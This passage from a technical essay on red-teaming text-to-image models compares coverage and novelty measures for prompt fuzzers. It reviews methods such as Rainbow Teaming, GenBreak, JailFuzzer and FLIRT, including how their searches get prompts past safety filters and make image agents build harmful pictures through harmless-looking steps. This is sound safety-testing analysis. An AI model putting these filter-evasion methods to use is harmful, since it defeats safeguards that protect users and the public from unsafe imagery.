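The changes are relative to pictures made without novelty search. Searching for new colours left the pictures more alike in their embeddings. Searching for new embeddings raised embedding diversity by about 25% during each interruption, but the generator then returned the pictures towards its usual patterns, and they ended up less varied by both measures. Zammit and colleagues add that even the pictures that differed most in colour didn't look very different to a person.

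*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) points out that researchers often don't check automatic measures of diversity against human judgement. It collected 24,591 human judgements of five image models to allow such a check. *T-DIG* (2026) uses a similarity measure, trained on human judgements, that compares pictures in one named respect, such as lighting or pose. A fuzzer with this measure could ignore the watercolour effect and compare only what people are holding. But somebody has to name each respect first, and a search for unexpected faults can't rely on a complete list of them.

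### Another meaning of coverage

Researchers who evaluate image generators also use the term "coverage", but they mean how much of a reference collection the model can reproduce. They usually measure both precision, which is the share of generated pictures that could pass for members of the collection, and recall, which is how much of the collection's variety the model can generate.

*CADMA* (2026) gives the formula for a common measure of the second kind. Let r₁ to r_N be the embeddings of N real pictures, and let ρᵢ be the distance from rᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real pictures. Then

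Coverage = (1/N) × the number of rᵢ with at least one generated picture within ρᵢ.

For example, suppose four real pictures lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and k = 1. Their distances ρ are 1, 1, 1 and 8. A single generated picture at 2.5 is within ρ of the real pictures at 2 and 10, so the coverage is 2/4. *CADMA* considers such scores too high. Its version shrinks unusually large distances and counts each generated picture toward only one real picture, which gives 1/4 here. In a test on artificial data with a known correct answer, the ordinary measure was off by an average of 0.20 and *CADMA*'s by 0.02.

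This satisfies the strict definition of coverage, with the N real pictures as the requirements, but it would guide a search for faults badly. If the reference collection contains ordinary photographs, the fuzzer is rewarded for reproducing them, and an unsafe picture unlike any of them does not count. With a collection of unsafe pictures, the fuzzer is rewarded only for faults that already have examples, though this could still be a sensible way to report how many known kinds of harm a search has reproduced.

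The Vendi score needs no reference collection. *T-DIG* describes it as the effective number of distinct images in a set, and *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) explains that it comes from the eigenvalues of a table of similarities. For n images, the table contains the similarity between each pair, with 1 for each image compared with itself, and every entry is divided by n. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the resulting table. It is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

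Two completely different pictures have a Vendi score of 2. If a tester adds two more copies of the first, the eigenvalues become 3/4 and 1/4, and the score drops to 1.75. The score therefore measures diversity, not coverage. It also can't distinguish ten different faults from one fault in ten settings.

### Rewarding new prompts

Two projects have tested something close to the distance rule on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both train a language model to write prompts instead of keeping a corpus. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after each attempt so that it writes more of what received a high reward, and they include novelty in that reward.

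Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, started from a common failure of this kind of training. If the reward is only the judge's score, the model finds a few prompts that work and repeats them. Their method adds a bonus for randomness and two rewards for novelty. One is higher if the prompt shares fewer runs of words with earlier prompts. The other compares meanings, and in simplified form it is

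B(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all earlier prompts x′ and φ is now an embedding of text.

In the image experiment, each method generated 10,000 prompts, and a classifier judged the resulting pictures. The language model received example prompts that the researchers had checked were harmless. The curiosity-driven version generated prompts that were much more varied in wording and meaning than those from plain reinforcement learning. The share of prompts that led to flagged pictures was "comparable". The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't give a count of distinct unsafe pictures.

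The two diversity measures are nearly the same as the two novelty rewards, so their increase is unsurprising. But Hong and colleagues calculated them only on prompts that exceeded a given harm score, in random groups of 100, so the successful prompts were in fact more varied. It is unknown whether the images were also more varied, because neither the reward nor the measures used them.

Their experiments on language models do include counts. Each method generated 120,000 prompts against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. The curiosity-driven version found about 50,000 different prompts whose answers scored above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with about 500 for the other methods. However, prompts counted as different if they differed by even one character, so 50,000 wordings of one trick would give the same total.

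There is also some evidence that new inputs lead to new outputs. On another language model, Dolly, rewarding new prompts produced more varied answers than rewarding varied answers directly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the reward for varied answers did worse because it compared each answer only with others in the same batch, so answers from earlier batches could keep recurring. If so, a fuzzer that looks for new pictures should compare each one with all earlier pictures.

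### Rewarding new pictures

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) first trained a language model on examples of successful prompts, then rewarded it for harmful pictures, for getting past filters, and for novelty in wording, meaning and appearance. The reward for novel appearance is minus the average cosine similarity between the new picture and a pool of earlier ones, measured with DreamSim, an embedding designed to match human judgements of similarity.

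Average distance from the whole pool is a poor way to detect duplicates. Suppose the pool holds 99 pictures of beaches and one of a gun, and the gun picture is 0.6 from each beach picture. An exact copy of the gun picture would have an average distance of 0.594, almost as high as the 0.6 the original had when compared with the beaches alone. The rule based on the nearest picture would discard the copy because its distance from the original is zero.

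Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared GenBreak with other methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three filters added. They trained GenBreak separately for each kind of harm. A higher figure in this table means more variety:

| Method | Wording, nudity | Wording, violence | Wording, hate | Pictures, nudity | Pictures, violence | Pictures, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.658 |
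| Curiosity-driven | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.866 | 0.418 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
| GenBreak | 0.713 | 0.681 | 0.661 | 0.370 | 0.479 | 0.419 |
| *ART* | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.740 |

The first row suggests roughly how much apparent variety can arise without new prompts. Plain reinforcement learning repeatedly produced almost the same prompt, yet its pictures for nudity scored 0.338, not far below GenBreak's 0.370. For hate, its near-identical prompts produced more varied pictures than either method that rewarded novelty. The most likely explanation is random noise, perhaps combined with a prompt vague enough to produce many kinds of picture.

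*ART* produced the most varied pictures in all three categories, but their average harm scores were between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 to 0.88 for GenBreak. A search can easily raise picture diversity by generating harmless pictures. GenBreak's pictures were more varied than those of the curiosity-driven method only for violence, even though that method rewards only new text. The comparison isn't quite fair to GenBreak, which had fewer prompts to choose from because it also had to get past the filters.

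Between 61% and 90% of GenBreak's prompts, depending on the category, got past the filters and produced an image with a harm score above 0.5. Less than 3% of the curiosity-driven method's prompts did, but that method had no reward for passing filters, so we can learn little about novelty from the gap.

To separate the effects, Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time, for nudity only. The rewards for new wording and meaning made the prompts more varied and stopped the model from settling too early on a few that worked. This helped it with the hardest goal, getting past the filters without using any word from a list of explicit terms. The picture reward made the pictures more varied but brought what the researchers call "minor trade-offs" in other measures, and they treat it as optional. They show the results in a graph without giving the numbers.

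Some evidence suggests that novel prompts help a search succeed, but this experiment provides no evidence that novel images do. Both projects attacked a model from 2022. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier methods on DALL·E 3 and two newer commercial systems, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, using stricter judges whose verdicts had been checked against people's. Methods with reported success rates of up to about 30% almost never succeeded in these tests. A search on such systems has few successes to learn from, so a good newness signal would be more useful there than on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

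Neither project shows that novelty led to more distinct unsafe pictures. GenBreak rewrote 500 seed prompts for each kind of harm, and its 89.7% success rate for violence comes to about 450 prompts. As with AFL's "unique" crashes, those prompts might expose hundreds of separate weaknesses or only a handful. An average similarity can't show which is true, and nobody has yet grouped the pictures by cause.

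## Newness measured by categories of prompts and captions

The tester can name in advance the ways in which prompts should differ, such as the type of harm, the setting and the people shown. Each of these is an axis with a few values, and each combination of values is a cell. The fuzzer keeps a prompt if it is the first in its cell or does better than the prompt already there. The empty cells list what the search has yet to reach, which a distance between pictures does not provide.

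The share of filled cells is coverage in the strict sense. Categories also reduce the problem of random noise if the label depends only on the prompt. A prompt for a street fight stays in the "violence, street" cell whatever picture the model generates. However, a prompt for toys that produces a picture of real guns then falls in a harmless cell. Labelling the picture instead would put it under weapons, but the label could again change with the random noise.

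### The best prompt in each cell

The usual algorithm for filling such a grid is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robots: the user picks height and weight as axes, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at each combination of the two. With prompts it would work like this:

1. Choose the axes and divide each into values. The grid starts empty.
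2. Run some seed prompts, give each one a cell and a score, and keep only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its prompt.
4. Run the model on the mutated prompt, and record its cell and its score.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt, put the new prompt there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

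Suppose the "violence, street" cell holds a prompt that the judge scores at 0.5. A mutated version scores 0.4 and belongs in the same cell, so the fuzzer discards it. Another scores 0.2 but belongs in "violence, classroom", which is empty, so the fuzzer keeps it. A search that used only the score would have discarded both.

Keeping the weaker prompt can help the search later. In a preliminary experiment on small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than three other methods, including random sampling. It also found a better single network than an algorithm that optimized only for score. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four of the final networks and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid.

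They add that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the user can go directly to any chosen cell, because the user can then try every cell. Nobody can design a robot with a given weight and energy use without building or simulating it, but a language model can write a prompt about violence in a classroom on request. Filling the cells therefore takes no search, and any benefit has to come from improving the prompts in them.

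### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language models. Its grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, so it holds 100 prompts. In each round, the method picks a prompt from the grid and separately picks a cell for the new prompt, favoring cells whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt, once to fit the new category and once to fit the new style. If the wording of the result differs enough from the original, the target model answers it. Another language model then compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer stays.

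After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from two Llama models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are percentages of the 100 prompts left in the grid and exclude failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with a success rate per prompt tried.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that only rewrote prompts within their own cells. The full method beat both. In a related experiment to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, writing questions from scratch filled 90% of the cells, while reusing earlier questions filled 97%. So earlier prompts seem to help as starting points, even when a language model can aim at any cell.

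However, the method files each new prompt under the cell it was meant to fit, without checking whether the rewriting made it fit. One of the two classifiers used to measure success required the answer to violate the assigned risk category, but neither checked the style.

A full grid can also contain nearly the same prompt many times, which counting filled cells won't reveal. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the check on wording, the search copied its strongest prompts into many cells. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording, which is 1 for identical prompts, also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79.

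They then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 such grids. On 300 prompts from three other grids, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, with the same categories and styles, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. Evidently one prompt per cell had exposed only some of the model's weaknesses in that cell.

### A grid that stayed mostly empty

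Samvelyan and colleagues leave images to future work, and the next two studies also concern language models. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a three-axis grid of 216 cells, formed from six ways of framing a request, six ways of encoding its text, and six ranges of length. Each search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 prompts.

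The searches filled 36 cells, or 16.7%, and stopped filling new ones at around generation 20. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough. But cells that no prompt can fill would also stay empty, and there are probably many of these, because every prompt wrapped the same short placeholder request in a template, which limited the lengths it could have. Mouret and Clune define coverage as the share of fillable cells that were filled. This avoids the problem in principle, but the tester seldom knows how many cells can be filled, just as a developer seldom knows which branches can never run.

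Filled cells didn't mean faults either. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score in any cell was 0.4, which stood for an ambiguous answer, so the search had no clear success on that model. Mitra points out that the scores were also equal, which left the algorithm no differences to guide its search. On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best score was 0.8. Small differences between the models mean little, because the judge looked only for refusal phrases and misread about 12% of a sample of 50 answers.

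A tester who distrusts a hand-made grid can let the groups form during the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, did this with two measures of similarity. One compared embeddings of the prompts, and the other used a language model to judge whether two prompts implied each other. On the same 3,139 prompts, the embeddings produced groups that mostly kept to one topic, while the implication test produced a few large groups that mixed topics. In searches of 2,000 prompts each, configurations that kept fewer groups sometimes scored as well or better, and keeping more groups didn't reliably make the successful prompts more varied. These groups lack a grid's main advantage, its fixed requirements, and their number is a weak guide to a search's success or variety.

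### Counting the cells

The number of cells in a grid grows quickly as axes are added. Five axes with ten values each give 100,000 cells. At six seconds a picture, generating one picture per cell takes about a week, and ten per cell takes about ten weeks. A tester with a budget of 5,000 pictures can reach at most 5% of the cells.

Software testers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings, and a common answer is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Take three axes with two values each. There are eight combinations, but these four prompts contain every pair:

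| Harm | Setting | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Indoors | Photograph |
| Violence | Outdoors | Drawing |
| Hate | Indoors | Drawing |
| Hate | Outdoors | Photograph |

Each prompt meets three requirements, one for each pair of axes, and together they meet all twelve.

Five axes with ten values each form ten pairs of axes, and each pair of axes has 10 × 10 pairs of values, so the list has 1,000 requirements. A prompt has one value on each axis, so it meets ten of them. Covering the list takes at least 1,000/10 = 100 prompts, and may take somewhat more, because 100 is enough only if no two prompts share a pair of values. Even with ten pictures per prompt, 100 prompts take less than two hours. A sixth axis would multiply the number of cells by ten but add only 500 requirements.

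AFL makes the same compromise when it records pairs of blocks and ignores the rest of the path. The drawback is also the same, since the search can miss a fault that needs three particular values together. Any three of the axes have 1,000 combinations of values, and 100 prompts can include at most 100 of them.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical fault. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real software in which testing combinations of two to four values could find more than 90% of failures. But covering every combination of four values across five axes would take at least 10,000 prompts. Nobody has shown that unsafe pictures follow the same pattern as software bugs, either.

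The best test of the idea on AI models comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) damaged pictures in five ways and questions in five ways, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations. Two of the four models failed under at least one combination on more than a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly under each kind of damage alone, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed.

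They then asked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with 25 combinations per question, the fewest that can cover every pair of values when two of the axes have five each. The ranges are across the four models:

| Order of the tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 40–46% |
| Every pair of values | 51–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 61–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other models | 66–80% |

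Covering pairs did better than chance but worse than starting with the heaviest damage. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs and finding failures are "distinct objectives". A tester who has records of what broke earlier models should probably use the first pictures to test those cases and use pairs to choose the rest.

### Objects and relations in a caption

The grids described so far all depend on labels that someone chose for prompts. A tester can instead have a vision-language model caption each generated image, extract the objects and relations from the caption, and count any object or relation not seen before as new coverage.

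*ACTesting* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) shows what this would involve for images, although it tests whether a picture matches its prompt, not whether it is safe. The method breaks a sentence into triples of an object, a relation and another object. "Two dogs and a cat sleeping on their human's bed" becomes (dog, with, cat), (dog, on, bed) and (cat, on, bed). It then replaces an object, removes a triple or adds one, and writes a new sentence from the result. It generates a picture from the original sentence and another from the new one, and runs detectors on both. The objects and relations that didn't change should appear in both pictures, and if any are missing, the tester has found an error.

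The experiment used 4,062 captions and five image generators, and produced 142,170 pictures. Changes to triples exposed an error in roughly 60% of tests, compared with about 40% when the researchers only swapped in synonyms.

*ACTesting* uses the triples as its oracle, but not to decide which prompts to keep. A fuzzer could easily use them as a newness signal by applying AFL's rule to triples instead of pairs of blocks. The fuzzer would keep a prompt if its picture contained a triple that no earlier picture had.

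The rule handles two cases that other measures failed on. First, a picture of a stabbing adds a new triple even if earlier pictures showed the knife and the crowd separately. Second, swapping a man's phone for a gun changes a triple, but repainting the scene in watercolour does not.

Gu and colleagues use 150 object classes and 50 relation types, which gives 150 × 50 × 150 = 1,125,000 possible object-relation-object triples. Most are nonsense, such as "bed riding dog", so the percentage covered would be nearly meaningless. The number of new triples per hundred pictures would be more useful to a tester.

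Mistakes by the detectors are a bigger worry. Gu and colleagues checked 100 pictures by hand and found that the rates of false alarms and misses were both below 10%. That is good enough for an oracle, but a search for newness magnifies the errors because correct triples repeat and soon stop counting as new. If the detector misreads a shadow, it can produce a new triple, and the fuzzer then keeps the prompt.

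Captions may not mention many relations. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) used a parser that found a spatial relation in only 4.4% of the captions in one standard collection and 6.5% in another. More than half of the relations found in the first collection involved the word "over". *ACTesting* avoids this problem by running its detectors on the picture itself, but it can then find only what is on its lists.

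### What a caption leaves out

A picture of a children's party might show a real pistol among the presents but have the caption "children around a table with a birthday cake". The judge evaluates the picture, so it may still detect the pistol. But the caption contains nothing new, so the fuzzer drops the prompt and doesn't search for other unsafe pictures near it.

A tester could try to measure how complete the captions are. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) does this by outlining each object the caption mentions and calculating the share of the picture they fill. This works for large omissions, but a pistol 30 pixels by 20 takes up 0.2% of a picture 512 pixels square, so a caption that leaves it out can still score above 99%. Asking the vision-language model directly whether the picture contains a weapon would work better, but the tester would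 have to think of weapons first.

The reverse problem occurs when one picture gets two captions. *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned images, includes captions of the same pictures by four models. One model writes short captions, while another gives far more detail about objects, relationships and style. The wording of the request also affects what a caption includes. If a fuzzer switched to the more detailed model halfway through, old pictures would seem to contain many new objects. Using the same model and request throughout prevents that, but two nearly identical pictures may still get different captions.

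*ACTesting* reduces the variation by merging words into classes, so "man" becomes "person" and "sleep on" becomes "on". A man asleep on a bench and a guy dozing on a bench then both correctly give (person, on, bench), but a corpse on a bench gives the same result when it should count as different.

Another precaution is to ignore objects that turn up only once. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used a vision-language model to look for things that an image generator adds without being asked. It made four pictures per prompt and counted an addition only if it appeared in at least two of them. A stray object that appears in one picture in ten will turn up at least once in four pictures 34% of the time, but at least twice only 5% of the time. The rule therefore removes most stray objects, but it also misses 95% of prompts that produce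 a gun one time in ten, which may be the prompts the tester wants to find. Looking for things the prompt never mentioned is still a promising way to find innocent prompts that produce unsafe pictures, since the unsafe content in those pictures is something the prompt didn't request.

### Harms outside the grid

Coverage measured by category doesn't account for harms outside the categories. The *Adversarial Nibbler* competition, which Quaye and colleagues ran for image models, had four deliberately broad categories of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) has a category for public health, which isn't among the four. A fuzzer that used the competition's categories could reach 100% coverage without trying a prompt about a public health harm such as a fake cure.

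The organisers expected gaps and let participants choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. That works when a person is looking at the picture. In a MAP-Elites grid, an "Other" cell holds only one prompt, so prompts for a fake cure and a dangerous stunt would compete for it, and the judge would first have to recognise both as harmful. The harms that participants describe also depend on who takes part. Of the 214 people who tried the website in the competition's first round, 88 submitted something. Quaye and colleagues estimate from visits to the site that more than half the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

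For these reasons, a filled cell shows only that the search visited an entry on the tester's own list. The list's categories may not match the differences in the model's behaviour, and the rest of the cell may still be unsafe.

Branches are a partial list too. If a programmer forgot to check whether a number is zero, the missing check has no branch, so tests can cover every branch without exposing the bug, but developers still find branch coverage useful.

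No coverage measure is complete, as the reply says, but the compiler takes its list of branches from the program, and each branch marks a point where the program does one thing or another. Nothing guarantees that a model treats a park differently from a street. It may fail equally often in both, and far more often at night than by day, a difference the list misses if nobody made time of day an axis. A tester can check for this by running a few dozen prompts in each of several cells. If the rate of unsafe pictures hardly differs between park and street, the tester could replace that axis with a more useful one. This makes the list somewhat less arbitrary, although the tester still has to think of night and day.

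### From 58 places to 535

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of what greater spread achieves for image models. They took 1,000 prompts from the competition, 250 for each type of harm, and had four language models rewrite each one using seven strategies, such as changing the place in the prompt. For each prompt and strategy, they grouped 20 candidates by meaning and kept one from each of four groups. This method, Seed2Harvest, produced 27,650 prompts, and five image models generated a picture from each.

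| | Original prompts | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Different places | 58 | 535 |
| Entropy | 5.28 | 7.48 |
| Flagged by NudeNet, a nudity detector | 41% | 31% |
| Flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter | 15% | 36% |
| Flagged by Q16, a broader classifier | 18% | 12% |

Entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread over the places. If pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. An entropy of 5.28 is equivalent to 39 equally common places, and 7.48 is equivalent to 179. This equivalent number grew less than fivefold while the actual number of places grew ninefold, because many of the new places are rare.

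Quaye and colleagues call the success rates comparable, but this is true only of the average across the three classifiers, which rose from 25% to 26%. Two of the classifiers flagged fewer pictures than before, and the third flagged more than twice as many.

Much of the gain in places was bound to happen, because the expanded set has almost 28 times as many prompts and one strategy is to change the place. A smaller set of 1,050 prompts, which the language models wrote from the strategies without seeing the originals, makes a fairer comparison. It names 130 places and has an entropy of 5.99.

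The comparison of success rates, however, puts the new prompts at a disadvantage. For the original prompts, the classifiers checked pictures that participants had picked out as harmful from up to twelve, but for the new prompts they checked one picture from each model with no such selection. Matching the old average is therefore a stronger result than it would be if the pictures had been chosen the same way.

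Still, the much wider spread of places didn't come with a matching rise in the rate of unsafe pictures. Whether it exposed more kinds of fault depends on the harm. A street fight that looks the same in 500 cities is one fault. A stereotype can depend on the place, because a model may draw the people of one country as poor and those of another as ordinary. Only Q16 was meant to detect bias, and it flagged 6.4% of the pictures from prompts in the bias category, so these figures don't show whether the extra places uncovered new stereotypes.

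## Prompt fuzzers that follow success instead of coverage

Some search tools for text-to-image models use prompts that have already worked to guide the search, and don't measure coverage of any kind. Their makers still call them fuzzers. JailFuzzer, built by Dong and colleagues, is a good example because it has a counterpart for nearly every part of a software fuzzer.

### What JailFuzzer keeps

JailFuzzer starts with prompts that a filter blocks, called target prompts. For each target, it looks for another prompt that the filter allows and whose picture still matches the target:

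1. Send the current prompt to the image model. A vision-language model looks at the result and decides whether the filter blocked it.
2. If it did, the vision-language model writes several new versions, guided by up to five earlier successes. If a picture came back but doesn't match the target, the new versions aim for a closer match.
3. A second language model scores the new versions before any of them runs. To predict what the filter will do, it uses up to ten earlier successes and ten earlier failures as examples. Only the best version goes to the image model.
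4. Stop when the CLIP similarity between picture and target reaches 0.26, or when the tries run out.

JailFuzzer gives each target up to four tries, then returns to the unsolved ones up to five times, with ten tries each. It starts from the original target every time, but by then it has more examples to learn from.

| Part | AFL | JailFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | Valid files | Prompts that the filter blocks |
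| Mutation | Mostly blind changes to bytes | Rewriting by a vision-language model |
| What it runs | Every mutated version | The version with the best predicted result |
| Sign of a fault | A crash | A picture that matches the target |
| What it keeps | Inputs that reach a new pair or count | Successes and failures, as examples |

Dong and colleagues call the scoring model an "oracle agent", although it predicts results instead of checking them. JailFuzzer uses these predictions to avoid generating pictures for prompts that will probably fail. Such predictions are of little use in AFL when a run takes a few milliseconds.

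JailFuzzer records each prompt as a success or a failure and never checks whether the picture it produced differs from earlier ones. When it looks up examples, it picks those most similar to the current target. A failed prompt that produces a new kind of picture is stored with the other failures and later serves only as an example of what didn't work. AFL would keep the equivalent input and mutate it further, even though it hadn't caused a crash.

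JailFuzzer does reward partial progress in one way. If a prompt gets past the filter but produces the wrong picture, JailFuzzer rewrites it differently than if the filter had blocked it. This works like one extra branch in the four-byte example, but the branch is the same for every target, so it can't lead the search anywhere unexpected.

The share of targets that JailFuzzer solves is a coverage measure in the strict sense, because the list of targets is fixed and each one is either solved or not. But the list contains only requests that somebody already knew were harmful. JailFuzzer also moves on from a target after one success, so it won't find a second way past the filter for the same request.

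*PROMPTMINER* (2025) uses "fuzz" in a similar way for a different task, recovering the prompt behind a given picture. It scores each mutated prompt by how closely the resulting picture resembles the given one, so it too searches towards a known goal.

### What the query counts measure

Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer on three versions of Stable Diffusion and on DALL·E 3. Against most filters, it solved every target with an average of 4.6 queries to the image model. Against the strictest filter, a text classifier, it solved between 82.45% and 89.89% of the targets, with an average of 12.6 queries. On DALL·E 3, it solved about 80%. The paper's text gives an average of 13.38 queries for DALL·E 3, but its table gives 15.26 and 14.49 for the two versions of JailFuzzer.

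These averages seem to include only the targets that JailFuzzer solved. In one test of the text classifier, it solved 88.3% of targets with an average of 15.45 queries. If each unsolved target used all 54 permitted tries, JailFuzzer actually needed about 22.6 queries per success (15.45 + 54 × 0.117/0.883).

The number of queries also depends on how close a match counts as success. At a CLIP threshold of 0.22, JailFuzzer needed 4.05 queries on average against the filter built into Stable Diffusion 1.4. At 0.30, it needed 23.16 and solved 90.82% of the targets.

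These tests could count a prompt as a success without a judge finding the picture unsafe. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) re-tested JailFuzzer with the nudity detector NudeNet as the judge. On the same 200 prompts, against a filter that also uses both text and image, the success rate was 13.16%, whereas Dong and colleagues reported 100% for a similar setup. The two tests seem to have used different versions of Stable Diffusion, but the gap is probably mainly due to their different definitions of success.

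Random noise also makes some successes less dependable. When Dong and colleagues reran the successful prompts with new noise, every prompt that had passed a text filter passed again, because text filters act before the model makes an image. Against Stable Diffusion filters that examine the image, only 50–69% worked again. A search that stops at its first success will therefore collect some prompts that worked only because of the particular noise used.

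All these results are out of date, since the models are from 2022 to 2024 and the *RISE* re-tests on newer systems are not known to have included JailFuzzer. The experiments on JailFuzzer's design are of more lasting interest.

Adding the memory raised JailFuzzer's success rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter from 81.65% to 100% of targets and cut the average number of queries from 12.11 to 7.04. The percentages fit 109 targets, not 200, presumably because the filter never blocked the rest. Showing the vision-language model 20 earlier successes instead of five cut the success rate to about 50%, which Dong and colleagues attribute partly to the limited length of text the model could handle.

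So past successes help, but much of the benefit could come from reusing a single gap in the filter on one target after another.

### FLIRT and the cost of repeating a success

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, shows how repetition can inflate a success rate. It gives a language model an instruction and four example prompts and asks it to write another. If either of two classifiers flags the picture made from the new prompt, that prompt can replace one of the examples.

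They tried several rules for replacement. The scoring rule drops the example with the lowest unsafe score if the new prompt scores higher. A more cautious rule, Scoring-LIFO, leaves most of the starting examples alone and replaces only the latest addition. If that example hasn't changed for four rounds, the rule replaces it even without a better score.

The baseline was an older method called stochastic few-shot. It generates 1,000 prompts without feedback, selects examples from them, favoring those that produced unsafe images, and then uses the examples to generate another 1,000.

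Mehrabi and colleagues report the share of prompts that succeeded and the share that were unique, averaged over three sets of starting examples. Under the scoring rule, 852 of 1,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded and 571 were unique. If "unique" means different from each other, the other 429 were repeats, so between 423 (852 − 429) and 571 different prompts succeeded.

| Model | Rule | Successes per 1,000 | Different prompts | Different successes |
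|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Scoring | 852 | 571 | 423–571 |
| | Scoring-LIFO | 697 | 973 | 670–697 |
| | Stochastic few-shot | 336 | 978 | 314–336 |
| Medium Safe Stable Diffusion | Scoring | 908 | 308 | 216–308 |
| | Scoring-LIFO | 563 | 951 | 514–563 |
| | Stochastic few-shot | 239 | 987 | 226–239 |

The scoring rule has the highest success rate on both models, but Scoring-LIFO found more distinct prompts that work. In another run, with a different language model writing the prompts, the scoring rule reached 86.6% with only 39 distinct prompts, 3.9% of the total. Stochastic few-shot reached only 38.0% in that run but found at least 338 distinct successes. It also needed twice as many images as FLIRT, counting those for its first 1,000 prompts, which these figures leave out.

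Mehrabi and colleagues made the scoring rule's prompts more varied by adding a reward for differences in meaning among the examples. Giving this reward more weight increased variety but lowered the success rate. The reward is weaker than a newness signal because it compares only the few prompts currently on the list. If the search drops a prompt and writes it again 500 rounds later, the prompt can count as different. FLIRT also adds a new prompt to the list only if it produces an unsafe picture, so it can't save a harmless prompt to build on later.

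### ART doesn't use its judges to search

*ART*, the method for finding ordinary prompts that produce unsafe pictures, uses feedback differently. One model takes the latest prompt and picture and outputs suggestions for bringing the picture closer to a chosen type of harm. A second model uses these suggestions to rewrite the prompt. After 50 rewrites, a group of classifiers checks all the prompts and pictures.

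By then the search is over, so the verdicts can't influence it. ART has no corpus either. It always continues from the latest prompt, even if an earlier one was more promising, and the two models receive nothing older as input. Its information about success comes from its training data, which consists of harmless-looking prompts whose pictures a classifier had flagged.

ART therefore can't get stuck on one prompt that a judge keeps rewarding, but it also can't learn during the search that a particular image model has an unusual weakness. A round takes about 20 seconds, and ART loses most of what the search reveals about the model when the next round begins.

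### Counting tool calls

Newer image systems may produce something closer to a software branch. In an image agent, a language model plans the work and calls separate tools, such as those for generating a scene, adding an object or editing a detail. *OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts that lead such agents to make harmful pictures through steps that each look harmless.

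OrchJail stores a list of the tools the agent called and the text it passed to each one, but only for successful prompts. It summarises the choice and order of tools, and a language model then suggests which parts of the prompt led to them. OrchJail uses these summaries to write new prompts and gives a higher score to those likely to produce a similar series of calls. A coverage-guided fuzzer would instead favour a series of calls it hadn't seen.

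AFL's rule would be easy to apply here. Suppose an agent has six tools, and the fuzzer records which tool follows which. There are 36 ordered pairs of tools, six possible first tools and six possible last ones, which makes 48 requirements to cover. If the corpus contains only the sequence "generate, add, edit", then "generate, add, add, edit" is new because one addition follows another. Unlike distances between pictures, these requirements are discrete, and the fuzzer can check them almost instantly.

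They don't fully replace branches, though. A search would soon meet most of a list of 48 requirements. Sequences of three tools would add 216 more, but the bigger problem is that tool names don't show what is in the picture. Adding a vase to a kitchen and adding a weapon to a crowd may use exactly the same calls, so the fuzzer would discard whichever came second. Counting the text passed to each tool would separate them, but then someone has to decide which texts count as different, as with captions. The planner may also choose different steps when it gets the same prompt twice, so a fuzzer should count only sequences that recur.

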